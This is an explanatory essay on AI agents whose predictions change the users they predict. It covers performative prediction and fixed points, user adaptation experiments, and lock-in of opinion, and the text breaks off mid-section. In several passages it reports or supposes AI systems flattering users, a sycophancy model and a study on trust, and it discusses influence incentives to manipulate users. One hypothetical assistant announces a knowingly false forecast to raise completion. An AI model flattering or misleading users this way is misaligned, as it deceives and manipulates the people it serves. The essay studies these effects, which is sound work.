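# AI agents that predict their own effects on the people who use them

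## What does it mean for an agent to predict its own effect on users?

An AI agent is a software system that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses outputs, such as messages or recommendations, to achieve a goal. Many agents work with people, for example by tutoring students, suggesting videos, advising patients or estimating whether a borrower will repay. Most of this work depends on predicting what the person will do next. But people react to what an agent tells them, and over time they learn how it tends to behave. An agent that predicts what its users will do therefore also has to predict how its own behavior will affect them.

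In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that any economic forecast with enough authority and reach would cause economic activity that changed the outcome being forecast. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) recounts his conclusion that theory and statistics alone could never make economic forecasting possible. A prediction that changes the outcome it is about is now called a *performative prediction*. Some performative predictions are self-fulfilling. For example, a video site that predicts a visitor will like a clip may display it prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to click on it. Others are self-defeating, as when a traffic service reports that a road is clear and drivers fill it.

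A prediction can affect a person who never hears it. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes a bank whose model rates an applicant as likely to default. The bank charges a higher interest rate, which makes the repayments harder to meet, and the applicant defaults. The paper also describes hospitals that use a model to identify patients likely to return soon after discharge. Because staff follow up with those patients, fewer of them return, and the forecast turns out wrong.

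### A forecast for Maya

Suppose that Maya has enrolled in an online course, and that an assistant tells her the chance that she will finish it. Call the announced chance p. A high number encourages Maya and a low one puts her off, so that her true chance after hearing the forecast is

f(p) = 0.2 + 0.6p.

The function f is Maya's *reaction function*, which takes the chance that the assistant announces and gives the chance that results. She has a 0.2 chance of finishing if she hears 0 and a 0.8 chance if she hears 1. Between those two forecasts, each increase of ten percentage points in the forecast raises her actual chance by six percentage points.

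Suppose the assistant ignores its own effect. It has correctly found that one in five students like Maya finish when they hear no forecast, so it announces 0.2. But f(0.2) = 0.32, so the forecast becomes false as soon as Maya hears it. In the terms that the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani introduced in 1954, 0.2 was right as a private prediction, which doesn't affect events, but wrong as a public one. Correcting the forecast to 0.32 doesn't help much, because announcing that number moves Maya's chance to 0.392.

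A *fixed point* is a prediction that is still correct after the agent has announced it, so that f(p) = p. For Maya, solving p = 0.2 + 0.6p gives p = 0.5, so she has an even chance of finishing if the agent tells her that she does. The shape of f determines whether a fixed point exists and whether there is only one. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) use the fixed point as their standard of honesty for forecasters who affect what they forecast, because a listener can draw no useful conclusion from p if the gap between p and f(p) can be large. They add that honesty in this sense is not all one might care about. Maya's teacher, for example, might well prefer an announcement of 1, which is false but gives Maya a 0.8 chance of finishing.

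To find the number 0.5, the assistant needs a good estimate of f. That estimate is part of its *user model*, the representation of a person that an agent uses to predict what she will do. Many user models are little more than records of past conversations and stated preferences. Such a record may show that Maya prefers short lessons without showing how she would react to a discouraging forecast.

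### One message, a long interaction, a known habit

The reaction function above describes the effect of a single message. If the assistant sends Maya a new forecast every week, f itself may change, because by the tenth week she may have gained confidence or stopped paying attention. An *adaptation* is a lasting change in a user's behaviour, beliefs or preferences in response to an agent. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) describes change on both sides of a long interaction. The chatbot adjusts to the topics a user pursues, the phrasings she accepts and when she leaves, while the user learns which wordings get useful answers and how to work around the chatbot's limits.

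Engineers have begun to build user models that forecast such changes. *Know You Before You Speak* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents PUMA, a system for counselling conversations. PUMA keeps a probability distribution over the user's hidden state, such as her uncertainty, engagement and readiness to act. One part of its model gives the probability of her next state, given her present state and PUMA's last move, and another gives the probability of what she will say in a given state. Before it replies, PUMA compares possible moves by their likely effects, favouring those that would reduce its uncertainty about the user and draw the kind of response it aims for.

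PUMA models the user's hidden state because people in very different conditions can say the same words. Someone who mentions that she has been on a new medication for two weeks may be calmly tracking her progress or close to giving it up, and the same reply will not suit both cases. On healthcare dialogue benchmarks that label the hidden state, PUMA tracked users better than strong language-model baselines and reached better outcomes over the course of a conversation. Its equations condition on the system's last move, but not on what the user expects of the system in general, unless those expectations happen to be part of the hidden state.

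Those expectations matter because they concern the agent's *policy*, the rule it uses to turn what it observes into what it says or does. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) formally defines a policy as a function from the history of an interaction to a probability distribution over the agent's next action. Users rarely see that function, but they form a view of it, and their view changes how any given message affects them.

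*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) contains a small model of how this works with flattery. Two users lean opposite ways on a question. The AI has a noisy signal of the truth and shades its message towards whatever each user already favours. Users who know how much shading to expect subtract it, and on average both move towards the same signal, so flattery of the expected size does not drive them apart. If the AI is more sycophantic than users suppose, each treats the excess as evidence for her own side. These naive users still end up closer together than before, but by less than users who expect the right amount of flattery.

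The same thing can happen to Maya. Suppose the assistant habitually adds 0.1 to its forecasts and she knows it. When it announces 0.6, she reads this as 0.5, and her chance is f(0.5) = 0.5. If the assistant drops the habit one day and announces 0.5, she reads this as 0.4, and her chance falls to 0.44. The same forecast would have been exactly right if the assistant had a reputation for frankness.

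The timing of a change also matters. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes changes that come before the other parties settle on their policies, when they can still adapt, from changes that come afterwards, when they cannot. Maya had already settled on her discount when she received the plain 0.5. If she had known of the new habit beforehand, she would have dropped the discount and the forecast would have held.

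A policy can affect people even when the agent doesn't tell them its prediction. In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, Naito and Shirado (2026) offered participants two boxes. One held a guaranteed dollar. The other held three dollars if an AI had predicted that the participant would take only that box, and nothing if it had predicted that she would take both. Participants chose without learning the prediction, and they knew their choice couldn't change the contents, so taking both boxes always paid a dollar more. Still, 41 of 100 people gave up the guaranteed dollar. In a separate group who believed that a random wheel had set the contents, 26 of 100 did, so the difference came from what people thought the AI could do.

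For an agent with very many users, effects of this sort can outweigh the effects of any one message. Askell and Carlsmith make this argument about honesty in *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how the company Anthropic intends its AI model Claude to behave. They write that because Claude talks with so many people, it is in "an unusually repeated game", where a lie that looks harmless in one conversation can damage trust in later ones.

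Once users respond to an agent's policy, the agent's own behaviour is part of what it has to predict. To predict what an announcement of 0.5 will do, the assistant must predict how Maya will read it, which depends on what she expects of the assistant. If she is well informed, her expectations depend on how the assistant actually behaves, and therefore on the rule it is using to decide what to announce. The assistant therefore needs a *self-model* in addition to its user model. A self-model is a representation of its own behaviour that it can use to predict what it will do.

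### Agents outside the world and agents within it

Standard theories of rational choice make little room for a self-model. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains why with two characters. Alexei is playing a video game. He observes it only through the screen and acts on it only through the controller, so for him the game is a function that takes in button presses and puts out pixels. He can hold the whole game in his head, and he never has to think about himself because he is not part of it. Emmy lives inside the environment she is trying to improve, so the action she takes is one of the facts about the world she is reasoning about. She is smaller than her environment and made of the same kind of parts, she has no clean channels for input and output, and she can reason about herself and change herself.

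Demski and Garrabrant call agents like Alexei "dualistic". Meulemans and colleagues call them *decoupled*, which is more descriptive because these agents treat themselves as outside the world they predict. An *embedded* agent, like Emmy, treats itself as part of that world.

A decoupled agent can still foresee its effect on Maya. It can treat f as a feature of the world, try different values of p, and find that announcing 0.5 leaves her chance at 0.5. It goes wrong when f depends on its policy. Suppose the assistant has always been frank, has learned f from Maya's reactions, and now considers adding 0.1 to its forecasts to encourage her. It predicts that announcing 0.6 instead of 0.5 will raise her chance from 0.5 to 0.56. This prediction is correct for a single message, but if the assistant makes a habit of adding 0.1 and Maya knows it, she will subtract 0.1 and her chance will return to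 0.5.

A more careful decoupled agent could repair part of the error by treating Maya's growing suspicion as an effect of its earlier messages. But she may be suspicious for other reasons, such as having read the developer's published guidelines or having a friend who uses another copy of the same assistant. In that case, her discount already reflects the assistant's policy when the first message arrives. The decoupled agent might guess the size of the discount correctly, but it cannot represent the link between the discount and what it is about to do.

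The embedded agents described by Meulemans and colleagues can represent this link because they predict their own actions together with everything else they expect to observe, so evidence about their actions also counts as evidence about the rest. If such an agent found that it tended to flatter, it could infer that users who know agents of its kind probably expect flattery already. Decision theorists disagree about whether an agent should use that inference when it chooses. An agent that predicts its own choices also runs into paradoxes of self-reference.

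### Having an influence, predicting it and pursuing it

A system can change how its users behave without having a model of them. In the last of their experiments, Naito and Shirado had 201 people play the box game for five rounds, with feedback after each. The "AI" was a script that made the same prediction every time, yet its accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2%, entirely because the players changed what they did. Some of this change was probably ordinary learning rather than trust in the AI. When the script always predicted that people would take both boxes, the second box was always empty, so anyone who took it alone got nothing. The script influenced players without predicting that influence, and an onlooker might have thought its predictions were improving.

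An assistant that works out f(0.5) = 0.5 before it speaks predicts its influence, but it may not choose its output for the sake of that influence. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives a test for whether an agent intended an outcome, that is, acted for the sake of it. The agent intended the outcome if some other act would have been just as good for the agent, had that other act been certain to produce the same outcome. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. If the money were coming anyway, he would leave the garage alone, so he intended to get the money. If the car were going to be destroyed anyway, he would still light the fire, so he foresaw its loss but did not intend it.

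The test separates two assistants that both raise Maya's chance of finishing the course. The first is rewarded if she finishes. It announces a chance of 1, which makes her actual chance 0.8. If her chance were certain to be 0.8 whatever she heard, announcing 0.5 would serve this assistant equally well, so it intends the rise. The second assistant aims only to give a forecast that remains true after she hears it. It announces 0.5, knowing that this raises her chance to 0.5 from the 0.2 she would have had without a forecast. If announcing 0.2 were also certain to raise her chance to 0.5, the assistant would still prefer to announce 0.5, because 0.2 would be false. It therefore foresees the rise but does not intend it.

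Under this definition, an agent intends the means to its goal as well as the goal itself. Suppose an assistant is rewarded for subscriptions, and it encourages Maya because students who finish tend to renew. The assistant intends her to finish, even though her finishing is only a means to the renewal.

An agent has an *influence incentive* when it could raise its reward by changing its user. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, point out that a system may not act on this incentive because it has too little data, training or capacity, or because its training settled on another strategy that was good enough. They also note that no recommender can make someone addicted with one recommendation, but a capable system that optimises over many steps could shift a user gradually.

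Kenton and colleagues distinguish agents by whether they would change their policy if their actions had different effects, and they use this to test whether an influence is goal-directed or incidental. A thermostat alone fails the test, because it would carry on as before if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with the process that created it passes. Kenton and colleagues apply the same reasoning to most policies produced by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. The policy no longer adapts after training, but training would have produced a different policy if other actions had been rewarded. An assistant might therefore flatter a user without calculating anything about them, because flattery worked on the people whose reactions shaped its training.

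## How do people change in response to an AI system?

Maya's reaction function was an invented straight line. To find out how real users react, researchers have changed what people believe about a system, or what it shows them, and measured what they do next. Some users choose their behaviour to shape what the system shows them later. Users also adopt a system's judgements and vocabulary, often without noticing. Most of the experiments end within a single sitting, so they measure how adaptation starts better than how long it lasts.

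### Acting with the algorithm in mind

A recommender system learns from what its users click, skip and like. Its designers usually assume that a like depends on the content alone. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, model what happens when this is false. At step t the system recommends an item Zₜ, and the user responds with behaviour Bₜ and gets a payoff U(Zₜ, Bₜ). A naive user picks the behaviour with the highest immediate payoff. A strategic user picks a rule for responding that maximises her expected total payoff over all T steps, given her beliefs about how the algorithm uses her behaviour. She might enjoy a cat video but scroll past it because she expects that watching it would fill her feed with cats.

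A strategic user will behave differently if her beliefs about the algorithm change, even if the recommendations stay the same. To test this, Cen and colleagues built a music player, recruited 750 people online and analysed data from 657 of them. Everyone heard random songs in two five-minute sessions. Before the second session, the researchers told one group that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, told another that it would give more weight to listening time, and told a third nothing new. People in the first group liked or disliked 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 in the second.

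The researchers also told a random half of the participants at the start that they would get personal recommendations at the end. This half gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes than the rest and skipped 3.0 more songs within the first five seconds.

Participants were assigned at random, so their beliefs caused these differences. Some may have done what they thought the experimenters wanted, since telling people that likes matter encourages them to click "like". But those who expected recommendations also made 6.9 more clicks on the player's other controls, which the instructions had not mentioned. Nearly half of the participants said they did similar things on real platforms, such as using private browsing windows or keeping separate accounts for different moods.

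People may also change their behaviour to teach an AI. Communications of the ACM's *Role Reversals* describes a study at Washington University in St. Louis that used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other either accepts or rejects the offer, leaving both with nothing if they reject it. Participants who thought their choices would train an AI rejected more unfair offers, at their own expense, and continued to do so once the AI was gone. The article doesn't give the sample size or effect size, so this is weaker evidence than the music experiment, but it suggests that people can keep up a strategic change in behaviour after it no longer serves its purpose.

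### Taking on a system's judgements and words

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) tested whether people absorb a system's biases. First, 50 people saw groups of twelve faces for half a second and judged whether each group looked more sad or more happy on average. Half of the groups were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. A neural network trained on these answers classified groups as "more sad" 65% of the time.

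The network exaggerated the bias because the human answers were noisy, with only 63% correct. When labels are hard to predict from the faces, favouring the more common answer improves a network's predictions. When the researchers trained the network on random labels with the same slight bias towards "more sad", its output was "more sad" every time.

Another 50 people then judged faces alongside the biased network. On each trial they gave their own answer, saw the network's, and could then change theirs. Their first answers matter most because they could not have been copied from the network. The share of "more sad" answers rose from 49.9% before people worked with the network to 61.4% in the last of six blocks of trials with it. A separate group who saw other people's answers showed no reliable change. The AI label also contributed, since the share in the last block was only 55.3% when the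 researchers presented the network as a human.

Accurate systems can improve people's judgement in the same way. In a second experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of a cloud of dots was moving to the right. After working with an accurate algorithm, their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. An algorithm that overestimated by 25 points raised their own bias from 0.6 to 2.7 points in 30 trials, an increase of about a twelfth of the algorithm's error.

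Glickman and Sharot also tested a commercial image generator, Stable Diffusion, and found that 85% of its pictures of financial managers showed white men. After seeing these pictures, participants who were asked to pick the likely financial manager from six faces chose a white man 38.2% of the time, up from 32.4%. A control group that saw abstract patterns showed no such shift. The comparison groups are good evidence that the systems caused these changes, but nobody has tested whether the changes last.

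Evidence on vocabulary covers a longer period. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) identified words that GPT models favour when editing human writing, such as "delve" and "meticulous", then searched for them in 824,634 podcast episodes of unscripted conversation. In the paper's latest version, the episodes run to April 2026. For each word, they built a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other words that tracked its use until ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

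Between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release, the share of science and technology podcast episodes containing "delve" was about 44% higher than expected from the control words (95% confidence interval 22% to 63%). Of the 36 words the models favoured most, 28 became more common. The claim that ChatGPT caused these changes depends on the control words showing what would have happened without it. The researchers found no comparable rise when they repeated the analysis with earlier dates in place of the release, which supports the claim. But podcasts can't show whether a speaker got a word from a chatbot, from something a chatbot had written, or from another person.

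In an experiment with 496 people, Yakura and colleagues tested whether people pick up words directly from a chatbot. The chatbot played a picture-guessing game with each participant and used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup", assigned at random. After a three-minute distraction, participants described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Only 15 participants had noticed anything odd about the chatbot's vocabulary.

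Use of "delve" peaked around mid-2024 and then fell, ending about 35% below its control in a sample covering all podcast topics. Newer GPT models used the word less. The public had also learned to associate it with chatbots, and Yakura and colleagues suggest that speakers began to avoid it for that reason. If they are right, a user model fitted to the first 18 months would have predicted more imitation just as people started avoiding the word.

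### Regular users of chatbots

Experiments of this kind provide little evidence about people who use a chatbot every day. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied 51 daily users in the United States, Germany and Singapore. Participants recorded examples of their use in a diary, and the researchers then interviewed them for about two hours in their homes and offices.

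Many interviewees said that chatbots had made them more capable, and errors rarely stopped them from using chatbots. One business owner asked a chatbot for an investor presentation and got several messages that it was nearly done, but the chatbot failed ten hours before the meeting. She made the presentation herself and kept using the chatbot. Others feared that they were losing skills, including a man who had to stop himself from asking a chatbot for help with a simple sum. Interviews like these show how people explain their own habits, but without a comparison group they can't show whether anyone became more or less capable.

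*Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (Li, Bianchi et al., October 2026) measured how well people performed a task after they lost access to an AI assistant. In the larger comparison, 111 people played the end of a game of Othello with help from a chatbot that had access to the best next move, then played two similar endgames alone. Another 100 people played all three without help. The assisted players finished the first game with 27.3 discs out of 64, compared with 21.5 for the others. In the later games, their advantage was 0.25 discs, too small to distinguish from chance.

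Players who more often explained their thinking to the assistant did better when they later played alone (a correlation of 0.36), while those who more often asked it for the solution did worse (−0.22). Players who asked for solutions more often did score better while help was available (0.375). A study of 139 people playing Connect Four also found that those who thought aloud more did better afterwards.

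These correlations do not show that thinking aloud caused the better play, because nobody assigned players to do it. People who explain their moves may simply pay more attention to the board. Li and colleagues adjusted for signs of skill from before the assistant appeared, and the correlations remained. But those signs barely predicted performance, even among people who had no assistant.

Two other studies followed users over repeated sessions. In *Tailored to you* (2026), participants rated a chatbot as more competent with each session, felt closer to it and told it more about themselves. The study does not establish that feeling closer made them disclose more. In *PAIR* (2026), a two-week trial of a conversational agent that responds to users' emotions, users' messages became about 4.3% shorter each day, while their ratings of the agent's helpfulness rose slightly. Nine participants described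 changing their wording or approach. One shortened her openings and waited for the agent's follow-up questions, and another learned to state emotions explicitly. But a third participant shared less because the advice had become repetitive. An agent that tracked only message length could mistake a user who was giving up for one who had become more efficient.

The largest study of individual users found much less change. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) followed 11,905 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot chatbot over six months of 2024. Over a typical user's history, messages became 6–10% more complex and the share of completed tasks rose by at most 2%. Changes in the whole user population were about three times as large, and differences between light and heavy users were about ten times as large. Heavy users already differed from light users in their first conversations. New users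 with different habits accounted for most of the population trend, which a developer who tracked only the averages would have mistaken for learning by existing users.

This finding does not contradict the experiments on judgements and words, because Hicke and Tomlinson measured coarser things, such as the type of task. They also averaged over many people, so changes in opposite directions would have cancelled out.

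### From changed users back to the system

Users supply a system's prompts, its ratings and much of its future training data, so a change in users changes what the system receives. The effect on prompts is immediate. Li and colleagues rewrote real messages from their Othello players and kept the rest of the conversation fixed. The assistant was more likely to give a direct answer when the rewritten message asked for the next move, and it described the board more when the message asked about the previous move. Someone who gets used to asking for answers will therefore tend to get less instructive replies. *The User-In-Context Framework* describes how such routines form as the chatbot offers possibilities, the user chooses among them, and the range gradually narrows.

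Ratings can also be misleading. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarises a 2026 study in *Science*, in which Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic replies can make people less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict, while increasing their trust in the AI and their preference for it. A developer who trains on those preferences gives the system an incentive to influence people. Users who act strategically also distort the data. The likes that Cen and colleagues collected depended on what people believed about the algorithm, so likes gathered under one algorithm may not predict behaviour under another.

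AI's influence on people feeds back into models most slowly through training data. Researchers had hoped that human language would protect future models from *model collapse*, the loss of quality and variety that can occur when models train on other models' output. Yakura and colleagues point out that human speech is no longer independent of the models if people are absorbing their vocabulary.

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, ask whether this loop could also narrow opinion. In their mathematical model, one AI and N − 1 people estimate an unknown quantity. Each person makes noisy measurements of it and also learns from the AI, which learns from everyone. The AI gives each person's stated confidence a weight λ₁, and each person gives the AI's a weight λ₂. People treat the AI's view as independent evidence, although it partly consists of their own earlier views, so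 they count the same evidence twice. The outcome depends on whether

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1.

The left-hand side is the factor by which old confidence grows on each trip from the people to the AI and back. If it is 1 or less, everyone eventually reaches the truth from their private and shared evidence. If it is more than 1, old evidence builds up faster than new measurements can correct it, and the group becomes certain of something false. With 100 people, this happens if both weights exceed 0.1. People may give each voice less weight as the group grows, and many will check facts elsewhere, so the threshold may be harder to cross with millions of users than it seems.

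Qiu and colleagues also ran a simulation in which 100 copies of a small language model played people with opinions on a contested topic. An AI "authority" reported a summary of their opinions back to them, and they updated their opinions in response. On all four topics tested, the group converged near one end of the range of opinion. But the simulated people had instructions about how much to trust the authority and received no new evidence from the world, which made convergence likely.

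Evidence from real-world use is mixed. Qiu and colleagues analysed WildChat, a public collection of conversations from a site that offered free access to GPT models, and measured the variety of users' messages that touched on morality, politics or religion. Over a year, variety fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at each of three dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model. Among the heaviest users, six tests examined whether the same person's messages became less varied after an update. All six found a decrease, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

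Something else may have changed around those dates, and Qiu and colleagues call the results early-stage evidence. Hicke and Tomlinson give another reason for doubt: WildChat overrepresents expert users and contains a great deal of automated traffic. They found that Copilot users' range of tasks and subjects narrowed by 10–30% over time, but that less active WildChat users explored more. Neither result measures opinion directly. Research on recommender systems has not settled the matter either. Qiu and colleagues cite experiments and observational studies on both sides, and reviews that reach no firm conclusion.

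### Speed, differences and awareness

To predict its effect on users, an agent would need to account for different rates of adaptation. People picked up a synonym during a short game and a bias over 300 trials, while Copilot users barely changed their habits in six months. Hicke and Tomlinson cite a finding by Zhu and colleagues that people's ways of phrasing requests form in their first three to five conversations. An agent may therefore influence those habits most in early conversations, when it has the least information about the user.

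An agent would also need to account for differences between its users, because a reaction function averaged over all of them might describe few of them well. In the music experiment, expecting personal recommendations led frequent users of music services to give 4.7 extra likes and dislikes, compared with 1.5 for infrequent users. Beacock and colleagues found that people with unstable lives tended to rely on chatbots for more intimate matters, and that people who doubted their own judgement deferred to chatbots more.

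Users cannot reliably report some of these changes. In the music experiment, 53% of participants said they had probably or definitely changed their behaviour between sessions. By contrast, only 3% of the people in the synonym experiment noticed the pattern in the chatbot's words. Participants who judged moving dots thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although the two effects were equally large.

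If Maya were skipping easy exercises so that her assistant would set harder ones, she could probably say so. But she might not notice that its pessimistic forecasts had made her more pessimistic about her chances. To find out, the assistant would have to ask for her estimate before giving each forecast, and check whether her estimates moved towards its forecasts over the weeks.

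## Can a prediction stay true once the user has heard it?

Maya's reaction function has one fixed point, 0.5, so the assistant can tell her a number that stays true. For some other people, every number becomes false once they hear it. Social scientists argued about this problem long before software made forecasts about individuals.

### The dispute over public prediction

Morgenstern illustrated the problem with a story about Sherlock Holmes, who is fleeing his enemy Moriarty by train. Holmes can ride to Dover or get off early. If Moriarty expects him in Dover, Holmes should get off early, but Moriarty can foresee that, which gives Holmes a reason to stay on the train. A public forecast seems to start the same regress. People react to it, the forecaster corrects it for their reaction, and they react to the correction.

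The philosopher Karl Popper called the influence of a prediction on the predicted event the "Oedipus effect", after the king who fulfilled a prophecy by trying to escape it. He thought that social scientists' influence on the society they study destroys the objectivity of their claims. He also made a stronger claim, quoted in Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History*, that "for strictly logical reasons" nobody can predict the future course of human history. But he based that claim on the growth of knowledge, not on people's reactions to forecasts. History depends on future discoveries, which nobody can know in advance. That argument doesn't rule out a forecast about one student and one course.

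Two papers from 1954 answered Morgenstern. *The Predictability of Social Events* (Grunberg and Modigliani, 1954) considered the market for a commodity. Forecasters announce a price P, suppliers adjust their plans, and the market price becomes R(P). Herbert Simon considered election polls, which can draw voters towards the leader or the underdog. Both papers proved that a correct public prediction exists if the predicted quantity stays within fixed limits and responds continuously, so that a tiny change in the prediction never makes it jump. Both proofs use a theorem by L. E. J. Brouwer, which takes only a few lines to prove when the prediction is a single number.

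Let f be any continuous reaction function, and define

g(p) = f(p) − p,

which is how far the announcement p falls short of the truth. If the forecaster announces 0, the true chance can't be lower, so g(0) ≥ 0. If the forecaster announces 1, the true chance can't be higher, so g(1) ≤ 0. Since g is continuous, it must equal 0 somewhere in between, and at that point f(p) = p. On a graph, the curve f starts on or above the diagonal and ends on or below it, so it has to meet the diagonal on the way.

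Morgenstern's regress shows that correcting a forecast step by step may never produce the right number, though one may still exist. Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the main difficulties of social prediction are already present when a forecast is kept private.

Palacio-Vera (2023) later gave reasons to doubt this in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*. He points out that forecasters would need to know all of R, including how far suppliers believe them, because the fixed point is different if suppliers only half believe the forecast. They might therefore never learn the correct prediction, even though it exists. He also describes a 1964 model by Rothschild in which prices settle at equilibrium if the public forecasts are perfect, but never if they are imperfect.

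Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in a model of a whole economy under uncertainty, a correct prediction may not exist, even in otherwise well-behaved cases, unless the forecaster relies on a very narrow class of data. An AI assistant uses a great deal of data about each user, so it would not meet that condition. But Jordan's result concerns markets, where each person's reaction changes the prices everyone else faces, and it may not carry over to private advice. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, still held that at least one correct prediction exists in most cases where public predictions defeat themselves.

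### Four ways of reacting

Suppose the assistant advises one group of students after another, and every student reacts to forecasts as Maya does. It gives the first group a forecast, measures the share who finish, and uses that share as the forecast for the next group. Maya's function has a slope of 0.6, so each correction leaves 60% of the remaining distance to 0.5. If the first forecast is 0.2, the forecast after ten corrections is 0.498.

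Now suppose the students are contrarians with f(p) = 1 − p, who relax when told they will probably finish and work harder when told they will probably fail. The fixed point is 0.5 again, but correction doesn't reach it. Announcing 0.3 makes the true chance 0.7, and announcing 0.7 makes it 0.3, so the forecasts alternate between the two forever. If the assistant instead moves only halfway from its last forecast to the observed result, it goes from 0.3 to 0.5 in one step. Full corrections close in on a nearby fixed point if the slope of f there is between −1 and 1, and move away from it if the slope is steeper.

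Other students might react to a threshold. Suppose those who hear a forecast below 0.5 work hard and have a 0.8 chance of finishing, while those who hear 0.5 or more coast and have a 0.2 chance. Every forecast below 0.5 is then too low, and every other forecast is too high. There is no fixed point, because f jumps across the diagonal without touching it. Institutions can cause such jumps too. Perdomo (2025) notes in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that school counsellors often give extra attention to students whose predicted chances fall below a cut-off. A student's true chance then jumps at the cut-off, even if her own reaction to the forecast would be smooth.

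Finally, suppose the students take both encouragement and discouragement to heart, with

f(p) = 3p² − 2p³.

Setting f(p) = p gives p(2p − 1)(p − 1) = 0, so the fixed points are 0, 0.5 and 1. The slope of f at 0.5 is 1.5, which is above 1, so each correction moves a nearby forecast further from 0.5. If the assistant starts at 0.4, its forecasts fall to 0.352, 0.284, 0.197 and on towards 0, and if it starts at 0.6, they rise to 0.648, 0.716, 0.803 and on towards 1.

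Palacio-Vera's model similarly distinguishes "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers avoiding a traffic jam, from "trackers", who do what they expect others to do, like depositors in a bank run. People in the model revise their expectations after each error. In a group with many hermits, a correct public prediction is possible whenever a correct private one is, even if forecasters don't know how far people believe them. In a group of trackers, the forecaster's main problem is credibility. If the trackers fully believe the forecaster, a correct public prediction is possible even when a correct private one is not, because the announcement settles what everyone expects.

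### From a single number to a model

Most predictive systems don't announce one number to everyone. They use a model that turns facts about each person into a forecast, and developers retrain the model as new data arrive. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, trace the study of this problem in machine learning to a 2020 paper by Perdomo and three colleagues. In its notation, θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. D(θ) is the distribution of data that results when people react to the model, and ℓ(z; θ) is the loss, a measure of the model's error on a data point z. The *performative risk* is the average loss on the data that the model itself brings about:

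PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ).

The parameters appear twice because a change in the model changes both its forecasts and the people it forecasts. A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is *performatively stable* if no other model would have a lower average loss on the data that this model brings about. Retraining a stable model on that data produces the same model, so stability generalises the fixed point.

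A developer who keeps retraining is doing what the assistant did with its groups of students. The 2020 paper proved that retraining converges to a single stable point if

ε < γ/β.

Here ε is the sensitivity of the data to the model, meaning the most the data distribution can shift per unit change in the parameters. γ measures how strongly the loss curves upwards around its minimum, and so how firmly the data determine the best model. β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change with the data or the parameters. Retraining therefore converges if people react to the model weakly enough relative to how firmly the data determine it.

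The condition is easy to check for a single forecast p and squared error, (y − p)², where y is 1 if the student finishes and 0 if she doesn't. Here γ and β are equal, so the condition becomes ε < 1, where ε is the steepest slope of f, ignoring its sign. Maya's slope of 0.6 meets the condition. The contrarians' slope has a size of exactly 1, so it fails, and their forecasts alternate forever. The S-shaped curve also fails, because its slope reaches 1.5 in the middle. Retraining still settles for those students, but where it settles depends on the starting point.

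In this basic framework, people react to each new model as if it were the first. Later "stateful" versions allow for lasting changes in people by making the new data depend on the previous data as well as on the model.

### True forecasts and low error

A stable forecast need not have a low performative risk. If the assistant announces p to Maya, its average squared error is

f(p) − 2p·f(p) + p² = 0.2 + 0.2p − 0.2p².

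This equals 0.25 when p is 0.5, and 0.2 when p is 0 or 1. The only true forecast for Maya, 0.5, therefore has the highest average error, and the two forecasts with the lowest are both false. Announcing 1 overstates her chance by 0.2, but it also makes her behaviour more predictable, which reduces the error by more than the overstatement adds.

This depends on how strongly Maya reacts. If her function were f(p) = 0.35 + 0.3p, the fixed point would still be 0.5, but it would now have the lowest average error. The change happens at a slope of 0.5. Whether a system rewarded for accuracy would move away from the true forecast depends on its scoring rule and training method.

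In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) also found that stable models can be far from optimal. They identified conditions under which the performative risk is convex, or bowl-shaped, so that a developer can find the best model by making small improvements. A convex loss alone does not make the performative risk convex. In Maya's case, squared error is a bowl-shaped function of p for a given outcome, but the performative risk is an upside-down bowl.

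Optimal models are also harder to recognise than stable ones. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that a developer can check whether a model is stable using only the data that results from its use, but to check whether it is optimal, they need to know how people would react to every alternative. For Maya's assistant, that could mean giving some students very discouraging forecasts to see how they react.

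### Finding a forecast without knowing f

The 1954 papers proved that correct predictions exist but gave no efficient way to find them. Perdomo gives one that works even if the forecaster doesn't know f and f has jumps. He judges forecasts by *multicalibration*, a stricter form of calibration. Calibration means that events given a 70% chance happen 70% of the time, and multicalibration requires this within many groups of people as well as overall.

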